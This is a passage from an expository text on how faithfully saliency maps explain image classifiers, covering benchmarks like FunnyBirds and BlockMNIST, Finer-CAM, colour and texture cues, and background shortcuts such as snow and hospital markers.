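The importance of a part $p$ is the amount by which the score of the bird's own class falls when the part disappears, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$. The map's verdict on the same part is the sum of the pixel scores inside its outline. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts both ways and compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correctness score averages this over $N$ images and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

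$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation. Suppose removal gives the order tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes. A map that swaps the tail and the wings has a correlation of 0.9 and scores 0.95, while one that swaps the tail and the eyes has a correlation of −0.6 and scores 0.2. The measure is a little harsh in that swapping the feet and the eyes lowers the score as much as swapping the tail and the wings, even if the network barely uses the feet or the eyes.

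A second score, contrastivity, measures whether the map changes correctly when the class being explained changes. If a bird shares its beak and wings with species A and its feet and tail with species B, the map for A should put more weight on the beak and wings, and less on the feet and tail, than the map for B does. Random maps would get about half of these comparisons right.

The third score, completeness, requires only a list of important parts. Hesse and colleagues list every part that holds more than a certain share of the map's total. Three checks test whether the list includes enough. It should cover a set of parts that suffices to identify the species, the prediction should stay the same when only the listed parts remain, and it should change when they are removed. A fourth check, which counts for half of the completeness score, penalises a list for including parts or background objects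 whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Without this check, a map that highlighted the whole bird would score very well.

### Which maps got the order right

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network. The table gives the results for four common methods on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 | Contrastivity, VGG16 | Contrastivity, ResNet-50 | Contrastivity, ViT-B/16 |
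|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Every method was weakest on correctness. The highest score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.58, and on ResNet-50 none of the four methods exceeded 0.18. Completeness scores were much better, at 0.86 to 0.95 for Integrated Gradients and 0.86 to 0.91 for LIME. LIME's maps could not rank the parts because in this test they marked pixels only as important or not. Overall, the maps were fairly good at finding the parts that mattered but poor at showing which mattered most.

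Scores depended as much on the network as on the method. Grad-CAM's correctness was 0.75 on VGG16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50, which has a coarser final grid. RISE fell by almost as much, even though it used the same kind of mask on both networks, so the grid can't fully explain the drop. On the transformer, Grad-CAM responded to a change of class no better than chance, while a version of LRP adapted to transformers scored 0.95 for contrastivity and 0.74 for correctness. BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and then combines the results, had the highest average over the three scores, at 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a map suits BagNet because the network's computation is already close to a sum over image locations.

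Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 is unusual in combining near-perfect contrastivity with a correctness of 0.59. The size of the parts may account for some of the gap. Contrastivity compares the same part in two maps, so the part's area cancels out. Correctness compares different parts in one map, and since a part's score is a sum over pixels, a large wing can outrank a small beak on area alone. Size can also raise a map's correctness. A map that coloured the bird evenly would rank the parts by area, and would score above 0.5 if the larger parts happened to matter more. Attention rollout, a transformer method that produces the same map for every class, scored 0.76.

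One of the original results was wrong. ProtoPNet, a network that classifies by comparing patches of the image with learned examples, had a correctness of 0.24, which would mean that its explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse order of importance. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this score to an error in the published code and corrected it to 0.75. The score rises to 0.83, above every method in the original study, if it is calculated from ProtoPNet's similarity maps instead of the rectangular boxes drawn around their peaks. A box around a beak can cover most of the head, so the eyes are counted as important even if the network didn't rely on them.

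Newer methods have improved correctness only slightly. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods on the benchmark's ResNet-50 and got scores from 0.54 to 0.61. Their own method, which builds its map from named concepts, reached 0.64, although they had supplied the five bird parts as its concepts. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, four related methods and SmoothGrad. The best correctness was 0.62 on ResNet-50 and 0.78 on the transformer. Two of the related methods scored 0.44 on ResNet-50, slightly worse than a random order. Their new variant got 95% or more of the class comparisons right on all three networks.

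Hesse and colleagues give two possible explanations for the low scores. Either the methods fail to convey relative importance, or one number per place is too simple a description of what the network does. Their own test shares the second problem, because removing one part at a time treats each part as if it acted alone. The result also depends on what replaces the part. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, stresses that a measured response is always relative to the altered image chosen for comparison. In that paper, changing only how pairs of images were gradually revealed to a network raised the total response by nearly 80%. FunnyBirds has the advantage that its networks trained on the altered images, but "the part that matters" still means the part whose removal, by itself, lowers the score most.

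### Gradients on a block without information

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) sets what looks like an easier test than FunnyBirds, where all five parts of a bird help to identify it. Each image in its BlockMNIST data consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, holds the same pattern of straight and slanted lines in every image, so it is useless for classification.

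A ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. A map of what decided the label should therefore highlight only the digit. However, the input gradients of both networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The result was the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten.

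Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights where the evidence sits in other images as well as in this one. To test the idea, they retrained the networks on images in which the digit was always on top. The null block was still uninformative, but no training image now had a digit in its position, and the gradients highlighted only the digit.

A toy version shows how leakage can arise in a network that makes no mistakes. Let the input be ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five numbers gives the right answer wherever the signal falls, so a network can classify perfectly with a score of the form

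$$S(x) = g(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = g'(x_1 + \dots + x_5) \ \text{ for } i \le 5, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = 0 \ \text{ for } i > 5$$

The saliency map correctly assigns no importance to the five positions that never carry a signal, but it assigns equal importance to the other five, so it doesn't show which one decided this example. Shah and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a solution that produces this kind of map separates the classes by the widest margin. A real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

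The gradient in this example correctly measures sensitivity, since a signal added at any of the five positions would change the score. The error comes from reading it as a map of what the network used. Shah and colleagues concede that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user who sees the null block highlighted will probably conclude that the pattern of lines mattered.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leakage in the toy example, where the empty positions are exactly zero. It doesn't do so in BlockMNIST because the lines in the null block are not zero and so keep some of the gradient. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block, and in some images LRP highlighted only that block.

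Occlusion measures only changes in the score, so if it attributes importance to the null block, covering parts of that block must have changed the score, though not by enough to alter the prediction. A block can influence the score without carrying any information about the label, and some of what looks like leakage may accurately reflect that influence.

### What adversarial training changed

Leakage largely disappeared when Shah and colleagues trained the networks adversarially, on images altered by the small perturbation that worsens the prediction most. Gradients then highlighted the digit but not the null block. The other methods also improved, except LRP on the ResNet-18.

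Arithmetic shows why this might happen in the toy example. The perturbations could change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering all five by that amount takes 1.75 off the sum, which turns a correct total of +1 into −0.75 and flips the answer. Simply adding the numbers therefore works badly under attack. Ignoring small values works better, because an empty position never exceeds 0.35 in size and the true signal never falls below 0.65. A network that does this is insensitive to the empty positions, and its gradient points to the signal. Shah and colleagues found this pattern in the adversarially trained version, though they leave open how the effect arises in larger networks.

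They also looked for the problem in ordinary images, where nobody knows the correct map. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient, made one dataset that kept only the top $k$% and another that kept only the bottom $k$%, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever $k$ was below about 40%. It was more accurate when the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, or from an ordinary fully connected network on photographs of house numbers. The method assumes that the new network learns the same features as the old one, so its results are weaker evidence than those from BlockMNIST.

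Adversarial training is of limited help in checking an existing classifier. It produces a different network, so a clean map of that network does not show what the original relied on. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

A map can also miss the decisive part by highlighting features that similar classes share. Grad-CAM's map for the Blue Grosbeak mainly marks the blue body, which the bird shares with the Grandala, rather than the wings that distinguish the two. *CASE* (2025) measured how often this happens by comparing the top-scoring areas in maps generated for different classes on the same image. Most of the five CAM methods it tested on four convolutional networks failed to separate competing classes, even when the classes had little in common.

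Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, subtracts $\gamma$ times the weight for a similar class $d$ from the Grad-CAM weight for the class $c$:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d$$

To see what happens to shared evidence, split each weight into a part $s_k$ that the two classes have in common and a remainder, $\alpha_k^c = s_k + u_k^c$ and $\alpha_k^d = s_k + u_k^d$. Then

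$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = (1-\gamma)\, s_k + u_k^c - \gamma\, u_k^d$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the common part disappears. With the default of 0.6, 40% of it remains.

Suppose one feature map responds to the blue body and another responds equally strongly to the wings. The body has a weight of 1 for both species, while the wings have a weight of 0.5 for the grosbeak and −0.5 for the Grandala. Grad-CAM's map for the grosbeak makes the body twice as bright as the wings. Finer-CAM gives the body $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and the wings $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, so the wings are twice as bright as the body. Subtracting one finished Grad-CAM map from the other would work less well, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. This would discard the wings' evidence against the Grandala, and the wings would get only 0.5.

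There is a good reason to explain differences between scores, which *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) takes as the starting point for a similar method, ContrastiveCAMs. Softmax probabilities depend only on such differences:

$$\frac{P_c}{P_d} = e^{S_c - S_d}$$

A feature that adds the same amount to every class's score appears in every single-class map but has no effect on the prediction. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, recommends often asking "why this class rather than the closest alternative?" for fine-grained tasks.

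Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on two bird datasets and one fish dataset. The table gives the relative drop for classifiers built on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The relative drop is how much more confidence the classifier loses in the correct class than in its closest rival after masking.

| Images | CLIP, Grad-CAM | CLIP, Finer-CAM | DINOv2, Grad-CAM | DINOv2, Finer-CAM |
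|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 (525 species) | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| FishVista (414 fish species) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.224 |

The gains are small but consistent. Zhang and colleagues applied the same change to two other CAM methods, and the relative drop increased in 17 of the 18 combinations of method, species collection and model. The size of the gain depends on which class is used for comparison. On Birds-525, comparing with the network's second choice raised the relative drop to 0.198, but comparing with its fourth choice left it at 0.174, the same as with no comparison.

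Finer-CAM's map also depends heavily on the reference species. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, which similar species share. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three species the bird was compared with. Each map may be correct for its own pair, so there is no single "part that matters". Finer-CAM often helped little when the classifier was wrong, and the CLIP-based classifier was wrong on about 42% of the CUB-200 images.

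Finer-CAM's subtraction has a serious drawback for finding spurious cues, because it removes whatever the compared classes share, including a shared shortcut. Zhang and colleagues show a bird on a beach where Grad-CAM highlights some of the background, and they count Finer-CAM's suppression of shared background as an advantage. But if the network recognises both species partly by the sand, the difference map won't show it. It is safer to look at the ordinary map as well, or to choose a reference species from a different habitat.

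### What a correct part map leaves out

Even if a map passes all of these tests and ranks the tail first, it doesn't show how the network combines the tail with the other parts. The beak and the tail could get equal scores whether the network needs both or either one alone is enough.

A saliency map that highlights the tail does not show whether the model is using the tail's colour or its shape. Removing the tail would not settle this either, because it removes all of the tail's properties at once.

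## Colour, texture and other cues with no region of their own

Two classifiers can rely on different properties of the same object and still have identical saliency maps, and a nine-pixel image is enough to show this.

### Two models with one map

Take a 3 by 3 image of a red plus sign on black. The plus covers five pixels, each with a red value of 1 and green and blue values of 0. The four corner pixels are 0 in every channel. Let $r_p$, $g_p$ and $b_p$ be the red, green and blue values of pixel $p$.

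Model A measures how red the image is and takes no account of where the red is:

$$S_A = \sum_{p} (r_p - b_p)$$

Model B measures how well the bright pixels fit a plus and takes no account of their colour:

$$S_B = \sum_{p \in \text{plus}} (r_p + g_p + b_p) \; - \sum_{p \notin \text{plus}} (r_p + g_p + b_p)$$

Both models give the red plus a score of 5, but their gradients differ. A's gradient is +1 for red and −1 for blue at every pixel, while B's is +1 for all three channels on the plus and −1 for all three in the corners. Yet gradient times input is 1 on each pixel of the plus and 0 in each corner for both models. Keeping the channels separate doesn't distinguish the models, because only the red channel is nonzero, so it receives all the attribution in both maps.

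Two edited images separate the models immediately:

| Image | Score from A (colour) | Score from B (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Red plus | 5 | 5 |
| Blue plus | −5 | 5 |
| Red X | 5 | −3 |

The X shares only its centre with the plus, so B adds 1 for the centre and subtracts 4 for the corners.

Most other saliency methods fail here too. A and B still give the same score if any pixels of the red plus turn black, because each score is the number of red pixels left. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP with a black fill use only such images, so they must produce the same map for both models. The same is true of RISE, which dims pixels towards black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline reduces to gradient times input when a model is a weighted sum. The unsigned gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is also the same for both models, but it is equally bright at all nine pixels.

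A different fill can distinguish A from B. Covering a corner with mid-grey (0.5 in every channel) leaves A's score at 5 but lowers B's by 1.5, so occlusion would highlight the empty corners for B. The viewer would still have to work out that highlighted corners mean the model uses shape.

For any $w$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $wS_A + (1-w)S_B$ also scores 5 and has the same gradient-times-input map. The map is therefore compatible with complete reliance on colour, complete reliance on shape, or any mix of the two.

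### Colour shortcuts in trained networks

ColorMNIST deliberately gives each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images, then shuffles or inverts the pairing in the test images. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a small convolutional network that classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, so it had mostly learned the colours. In their example, the network labelled a zero as a nine when the zero had the colour of the training nines. Grad-CAM highlights the digit, which is the correct location, but this explains the mistake only to someone who already knows what colour the nines were.

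CLEVR-Hans, which Stammer and colleagues built from rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, is a more demanding test because each scene contains several objects. In the three-class version, scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training and validation image but randomly coloured in the test images. Scenes in the second class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in the training images but can be metal or rubber in the test images. The third class has no planted cue.

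A convolutional network classified 99.6% of the validation images correctly but only 70.3% of the test images. The grey cube caused most of this drop, and the metal sphere caused little of it. The Grad-CAM maps were too vague to show whether the network had learned the right pair of objects, let alone which of their properties it used.

Stammer and colleagues then tried to correct the network by penalising any difference during training between its Grad-CAM maps and the outlines of the relevant objects. The new maps clearly highlighted those objects, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The penalty can push the network towards the cube, but it cannot stop the network from using the cube's colour. The same correction worked better on a version with seven classes, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3%, possibly because some of the errors there involved the wrong objects.

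They also built a model that first converts the scene into a list of objects, with the shape, size, colour, material and position of each, and then classifies the list. This model learned the planted cues too, but its explanations have a separate entry for colour, which allowed them to impose a single rule that grey must not count. Such a rule can't be written in terms of a heatmap. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, although accuracy over all three classes rose by less than two points. The comparison with the ordinary network isn't quite fair, since the first stage of this model had learned from labels for every attribute.

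In CLEVR-Hans the experimenters had to infer from the accuracies what the network used. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, set up a cleaner comparison. They trained two simple classifiers on the features of one frozen network, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. The four combinations of colour and shape were equally common, so neither classifier could gain anything from the other's property. On a picture of a blue cube and another of a red ball, the two classifiers had nearly identical Grad-CAM maps. Both maps highlighted the object and left out a yellow cylinder nearby. The demonstration has only two pictures, but they are ordinary ones, and the classifiers differ in exactly the respect that the maps fail to show. (TextCAM itself attaches words to the map, and it gave "cube" for one classifier and "blue" for the other.)

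Zhao and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on images in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They then switched off the 175 features, out of 2,048, that carried the most information about colour. Accuracy on a test set with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, and they conclude that the classifier now relied less on colour. Their figures support this only weakly, because accuracy on images with the biased colours rose almost as much, from 87.7% to 95.3%, and the gap between the two tests shrank by just one point, from 12 to 11. The Grad-CAM maps stayed in the same places after the edit, so they did not show whatever change in the classifier raised accuracy by about eight points.

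The problem extends beyond colour. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) compared a "big nose" and a "pointy nose" face classifier. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all highlighted the nose, and the maps for the two classifiers were indistinguishable. Yet the classifiers respond in nearly opposite ways, because when Cohen and colleagues edited faces to lower the "pointy nose" output, the "big nose" output rose by an average of 0.86 for every 1.0 that the "pointy nose" output fell. Someone with only the maps would more naturally conclude that the classifiers agree.

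The comparison of maps is a single example, and the classifiers share all layers but the last, which makes similar maps more likely. Gradients are usually displayed as magnitudes, which may also contribute to the similarity. If one classifier's score were the negative of another's, their gradients would differ only in sign, and their magnitude maps would be the same.

### The dispute over texture

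These experiments show that a network can rely on the wrong property of the right object. How often ordinary networks do so is a matter of dispute, and most of the argument has been about texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture, whereas people favour shape. They used neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. A network that answers "clock" has followed the texture. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

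$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

and answers that match neither don't count. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, put the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 on these images at 0.77, which corresponds to a shape bias of 0.23.

If that figure applied to ordinary photographs, it would be a problem for anyone who relies on saliency maps, because a cat's fur covers the same pixels as the cat.

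Later work has weakened the finding. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the style transfer spread texture over the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more texture than shape. The transferred patterns also carried colour and bits of outline. Participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

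Burgert and colleagues removed one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but different training, and the last two rows are vision transformers.

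| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

By this measure, the older network depended most on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and better training removed much of that dependence. The transformer ViT differed little from a well-trained ResNet-50, so architecture alone does not determine which cues a network uses.

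The columns are hard to compare, though. The researchers found that the smoothing filter left about half of the fine variation in the images, so a network that kept 80% of its accuracy still had some texture to use. Shuffling the pieces also creates false edges where they meet. Most of the test photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may make the networks look more robust than they are.

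Kim and colleagues object to the original score itself. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the first can barely recognise either. Accuracy can be nearly this low in practice. When convolutional networks could choose from all of their classes, they named the shape in 4% of the original test images and the texture in 21%. People also had trouble, and agreed only weakly on which texture they were looking at.

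Kim and colleagues made a new set of 6,000 images, in which objects that people recognise by shape appear without texture and materials that people recognise by texture appear without an outline. On this set, the texture preference of ResNet-50 fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost even. But the new test presents each cue by itself, so it measures how well a network can read shape and texture separately, not which of the two it uses in a photograph that contains both.

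The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture now looks doubtful, as does any other general rule about which cues they rely on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, the networks for medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, while those for aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to the loss of texture. Colour in a medical image may be good evidence, but it may also come from the equipment or the stain.

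### Reading texture from the width of a map

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to infer how much a network relies on texture from the size of the highlighted area. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet together with smoothed copies of its images, which keep the edges but lose much of the texture. Its Grad-CAM maps covered a larger area than an ordinary network's and included the objects' outlines. For one bird, the ordinary network's map covered only the body, while the map from the network trained with smoothed images covered the whole animal. The researchers interpreted the narrower maps as a sign of attention to texture and the wider ones as a sign of attention to shape.

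There is good evidence that the two networks differed in the way intended. On sketches, which have almost no texture, the network with smoothed training images got 24.5% right and the ordinary one 13.0%. What is doubtful is the step from width to property. Mishra and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure their area. The examples in the main comparison are all images that the new network classified correctly and the ordinary one did not, so the difference in width might have to do with the error and not with texture. (They put the opposite cases in a supplement.)

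It isn't clear why texture should produce a narrow map. Fur or plumage usually covers most of an animal, so a network that relied on it might well have a broad map. One would expect a narrow map from a network that relied on a single distinctive part, and the results of Burgert and colleagues suggest that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 relied heavily on local shape of that kind. The colour and shape classifiers of Zhao and colleagues used different properties but had maps of about the same extent. Width could become a usable sign if someone measured it in many networks whose reliance on texture was known from other tests, but the 2020 comparison is too small for that.

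### A cue that fills the frame

Blur and compression traces extend over the whole image, unlike colour and texture, which belong to an object. Experimenters sometimes add such cues deliberately, but Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, encountered one by accident.

They were building a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, where a fake picture of a damaged item can get the sender a refund. They also wanted a saliency map to use as evidence if someone appealed a rejection. Their data consisted of 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 images from ten generators, with no product appearing in both the training and test images. They scored detectors by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.09 on their test, which is the share of generated images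 in it.

The strongest detector scored 0.9999, but mostly because the real and generated images were in different file formats. The website that hosted the real photographs had stored them as WebP, while the generated images were JPEGs. Both formats save space by discarding fine detail, and they leave different traces. After Kuturin and colleagues re-encoded the generated test images as WebP, the detector's score fell to 0.7254. To check that the re-encoding had not destroyed the evidence of generation, they ran the same files through five public detectors, whose scores moved by at most 0.07. This check is weak because those detectors did poorly even before the re-encoding.

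As a fix, the researchers converted all the generated images to WebP and trained a new detector. It scored 0.9976 on converted images, but it caught only a quarter of generated images in their original format, and its median estimate of the probability that these were fake was 0.0004. Because the researchers had converted only the generated images, the detector had learned to recognise the conversion.

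Putting both classes through the same final encoding raised the score on unconverted files by 0.176. The final version of the detector scored 0.892 on those files but was still sensitive to compression. In a test of 3,000 images, each encoded in eight ways, a third crossed the detector's threshold under at least one encoding.

Changing the encoding exposed the shortcut, much as changing the colour of the plus sign separates models A and B. Saliency maps played no part in finding it. It is also unclear what a correct map of the original detector would have looked like. If every part of the photograph carried the trace equally, the map should be uniform, but a display that stretches each map to the full colour scale would turn small irregularities into bright patches. Kuturin and colleagues did not test this, because they compared maps only for the two later detectors.

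### Seventeen maps and a random one

The comparison treats a saliency map as a claim about causes. Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions of each image in the order the map ranked them and recorded the average drop in the detector's score. To pass, a map had to produce a larger drop than a map of random noise, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. Two other controls, a blob in the centre of the image and a drawing of its edges, also did not depend on the detector. Together with fifteen saliency methods, they gave seventeen maps to compare with the random one.

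They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region, and 60 images generated from scratch. The table gives the advantage of selected methods over the random map, using the final detector. The last column measures how well each map's ranking of pixels matches the region the tool was asked to alter. The random map scores 0.17 on this measure.

| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated images | Match with edited region |
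|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 | – |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.18 |
| Centre control | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.46 |
| Edge control | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.38 |

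Twelve of the seventeen maps passed on the edited photographs, and eight passed on the generated ones. The first five methods in the table passed on both. No version of Grad-CAM passed on either, nor did the centre or edge control. RISE has no entry in the last column because only five of its 200 maps contained any positive score.

With the detector from the first repair, no map did better than random on the edited photographs. That detector labelled 96 out of 100 of them real, and its score was nearly constant, so there was little for a map to explain. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of saliency methods depends on the detector as much as on the methods.

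Attention rollout, for example, combines the attention weights inside the image encoder, which is frozen and identical in both detectors. It does not use the small trained network that turns the encoder's features into a verdict. It should therefore produce the same map for both detectors, yet it failed with one and came third with the other. Evidently a map can pass this test without using the trained part of a detector, so passing is a modest achievement.

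Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the cue may be uniform across the image. Blurring any region would then lower the score equally, and even a correct map could not beat a random one. The eight passes on generated images suggest that the final detector's evidence was at least somewhat uneven. The passes could also have occurred because blurring damages detailed areas more than plain ones, which would favour any map that highlights detail. The edge control's failure is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

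Kuturin and colleagues also tried filling the regions with an average colour instead of blurring them. With the earlier detector, this turned the advantage of their own region-based methods into a disadvantage. They did not repeat the test with the final detector, so the figures in the table apply only to blurring.

A match with the edited region, given in the last column, can be misleading. The centre control does not use the detector, yet it scored 0.46, level with the best saliency method, because the edits tended to be near the middle. One of the researchers' own methods passed the blurring test on both sets of images but matched the edited region worse than random noise did. The outlines are also imprecise. For one of the three editing tools, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the region it was supposed to change.

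Kuturin and colleagues say they have not found a faithful explanation. They think a faithful method must beat a map that does not depend on the detector, but that doing so does not prove the method faithful. A method that fails this test on so few images may still contain information. They ran no study with moderators, so they do not know whether any of the maps would help a person judge a photograph. They would still display one next to the detector's result, but as "a localiser, not an explanation".

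## Background cues that saliency maps expose

Saliency maps have been most successful at exposing cues in the background. For example, a classifier may recognise wolves by the snow around them. The snow is visible in the photograph being inspected and occupies different pixels from the wolf, so a map that highlights it is enough to show that something is wrong.

A saliency map can expose a background cue only if the image contains it. A map of a wolf on grass can't highlight snow, so someone can inspect dozens of maps without seeing an image that contains the cue.

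### Snow, a source tag and hospital markers

The best-known demonstration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

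They then showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one course in machine learning, ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first from the photographs alone and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

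Some of that change may have come from looking at the same photographs twice, since every student saw the explanations and there was no control group. Twelve students had also suspected the snow before seeing the explanations, so the cue was not well hidden. The classifier was an extreme case too, because Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose. It used features from an early layer of a large network, which probably represent edges and patches of colour rather than animals.

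Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. For one horse photograph, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Nobody had planted the tags, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing them.

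Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They found the tag by using the map, but the edits are stronger evidence that it affected the answer.

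Medical images contain many background cues. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs did well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The radiographs of patients with and without the disease came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers put in the frame to mark left and right. These letters are easy to notice in a map, but a difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines would be much harder to notice, even though a network could use it just as well.

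Skin photographs provide a similar case. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Two of the networks performed equally well overall, but for one melanoma, the first was 99.9% confident that it was a melanoma and the second was 99.6% confident that it was a mole. Grad-CAM and SHAP maps for the second network highlighted the dark corners that a dermatoscope often leaves in a picture, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Young and colleagues did not report testing whether removing the corners changed the answer, so this evidence is weaker than that for the horse tag.

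They also found that most of their maps were too coarse to contain clear clinical information. In one example, the Grad-CAM highlight covered almost the whole lesion. They therefore suggest that a map that clearly falls outside the lesion could be a reason to ignore the diagnosis, although a map on the lesion is no reason to trust it.

### Sorting thousands of maps

A whole dataset has too many maps to inspect one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group.

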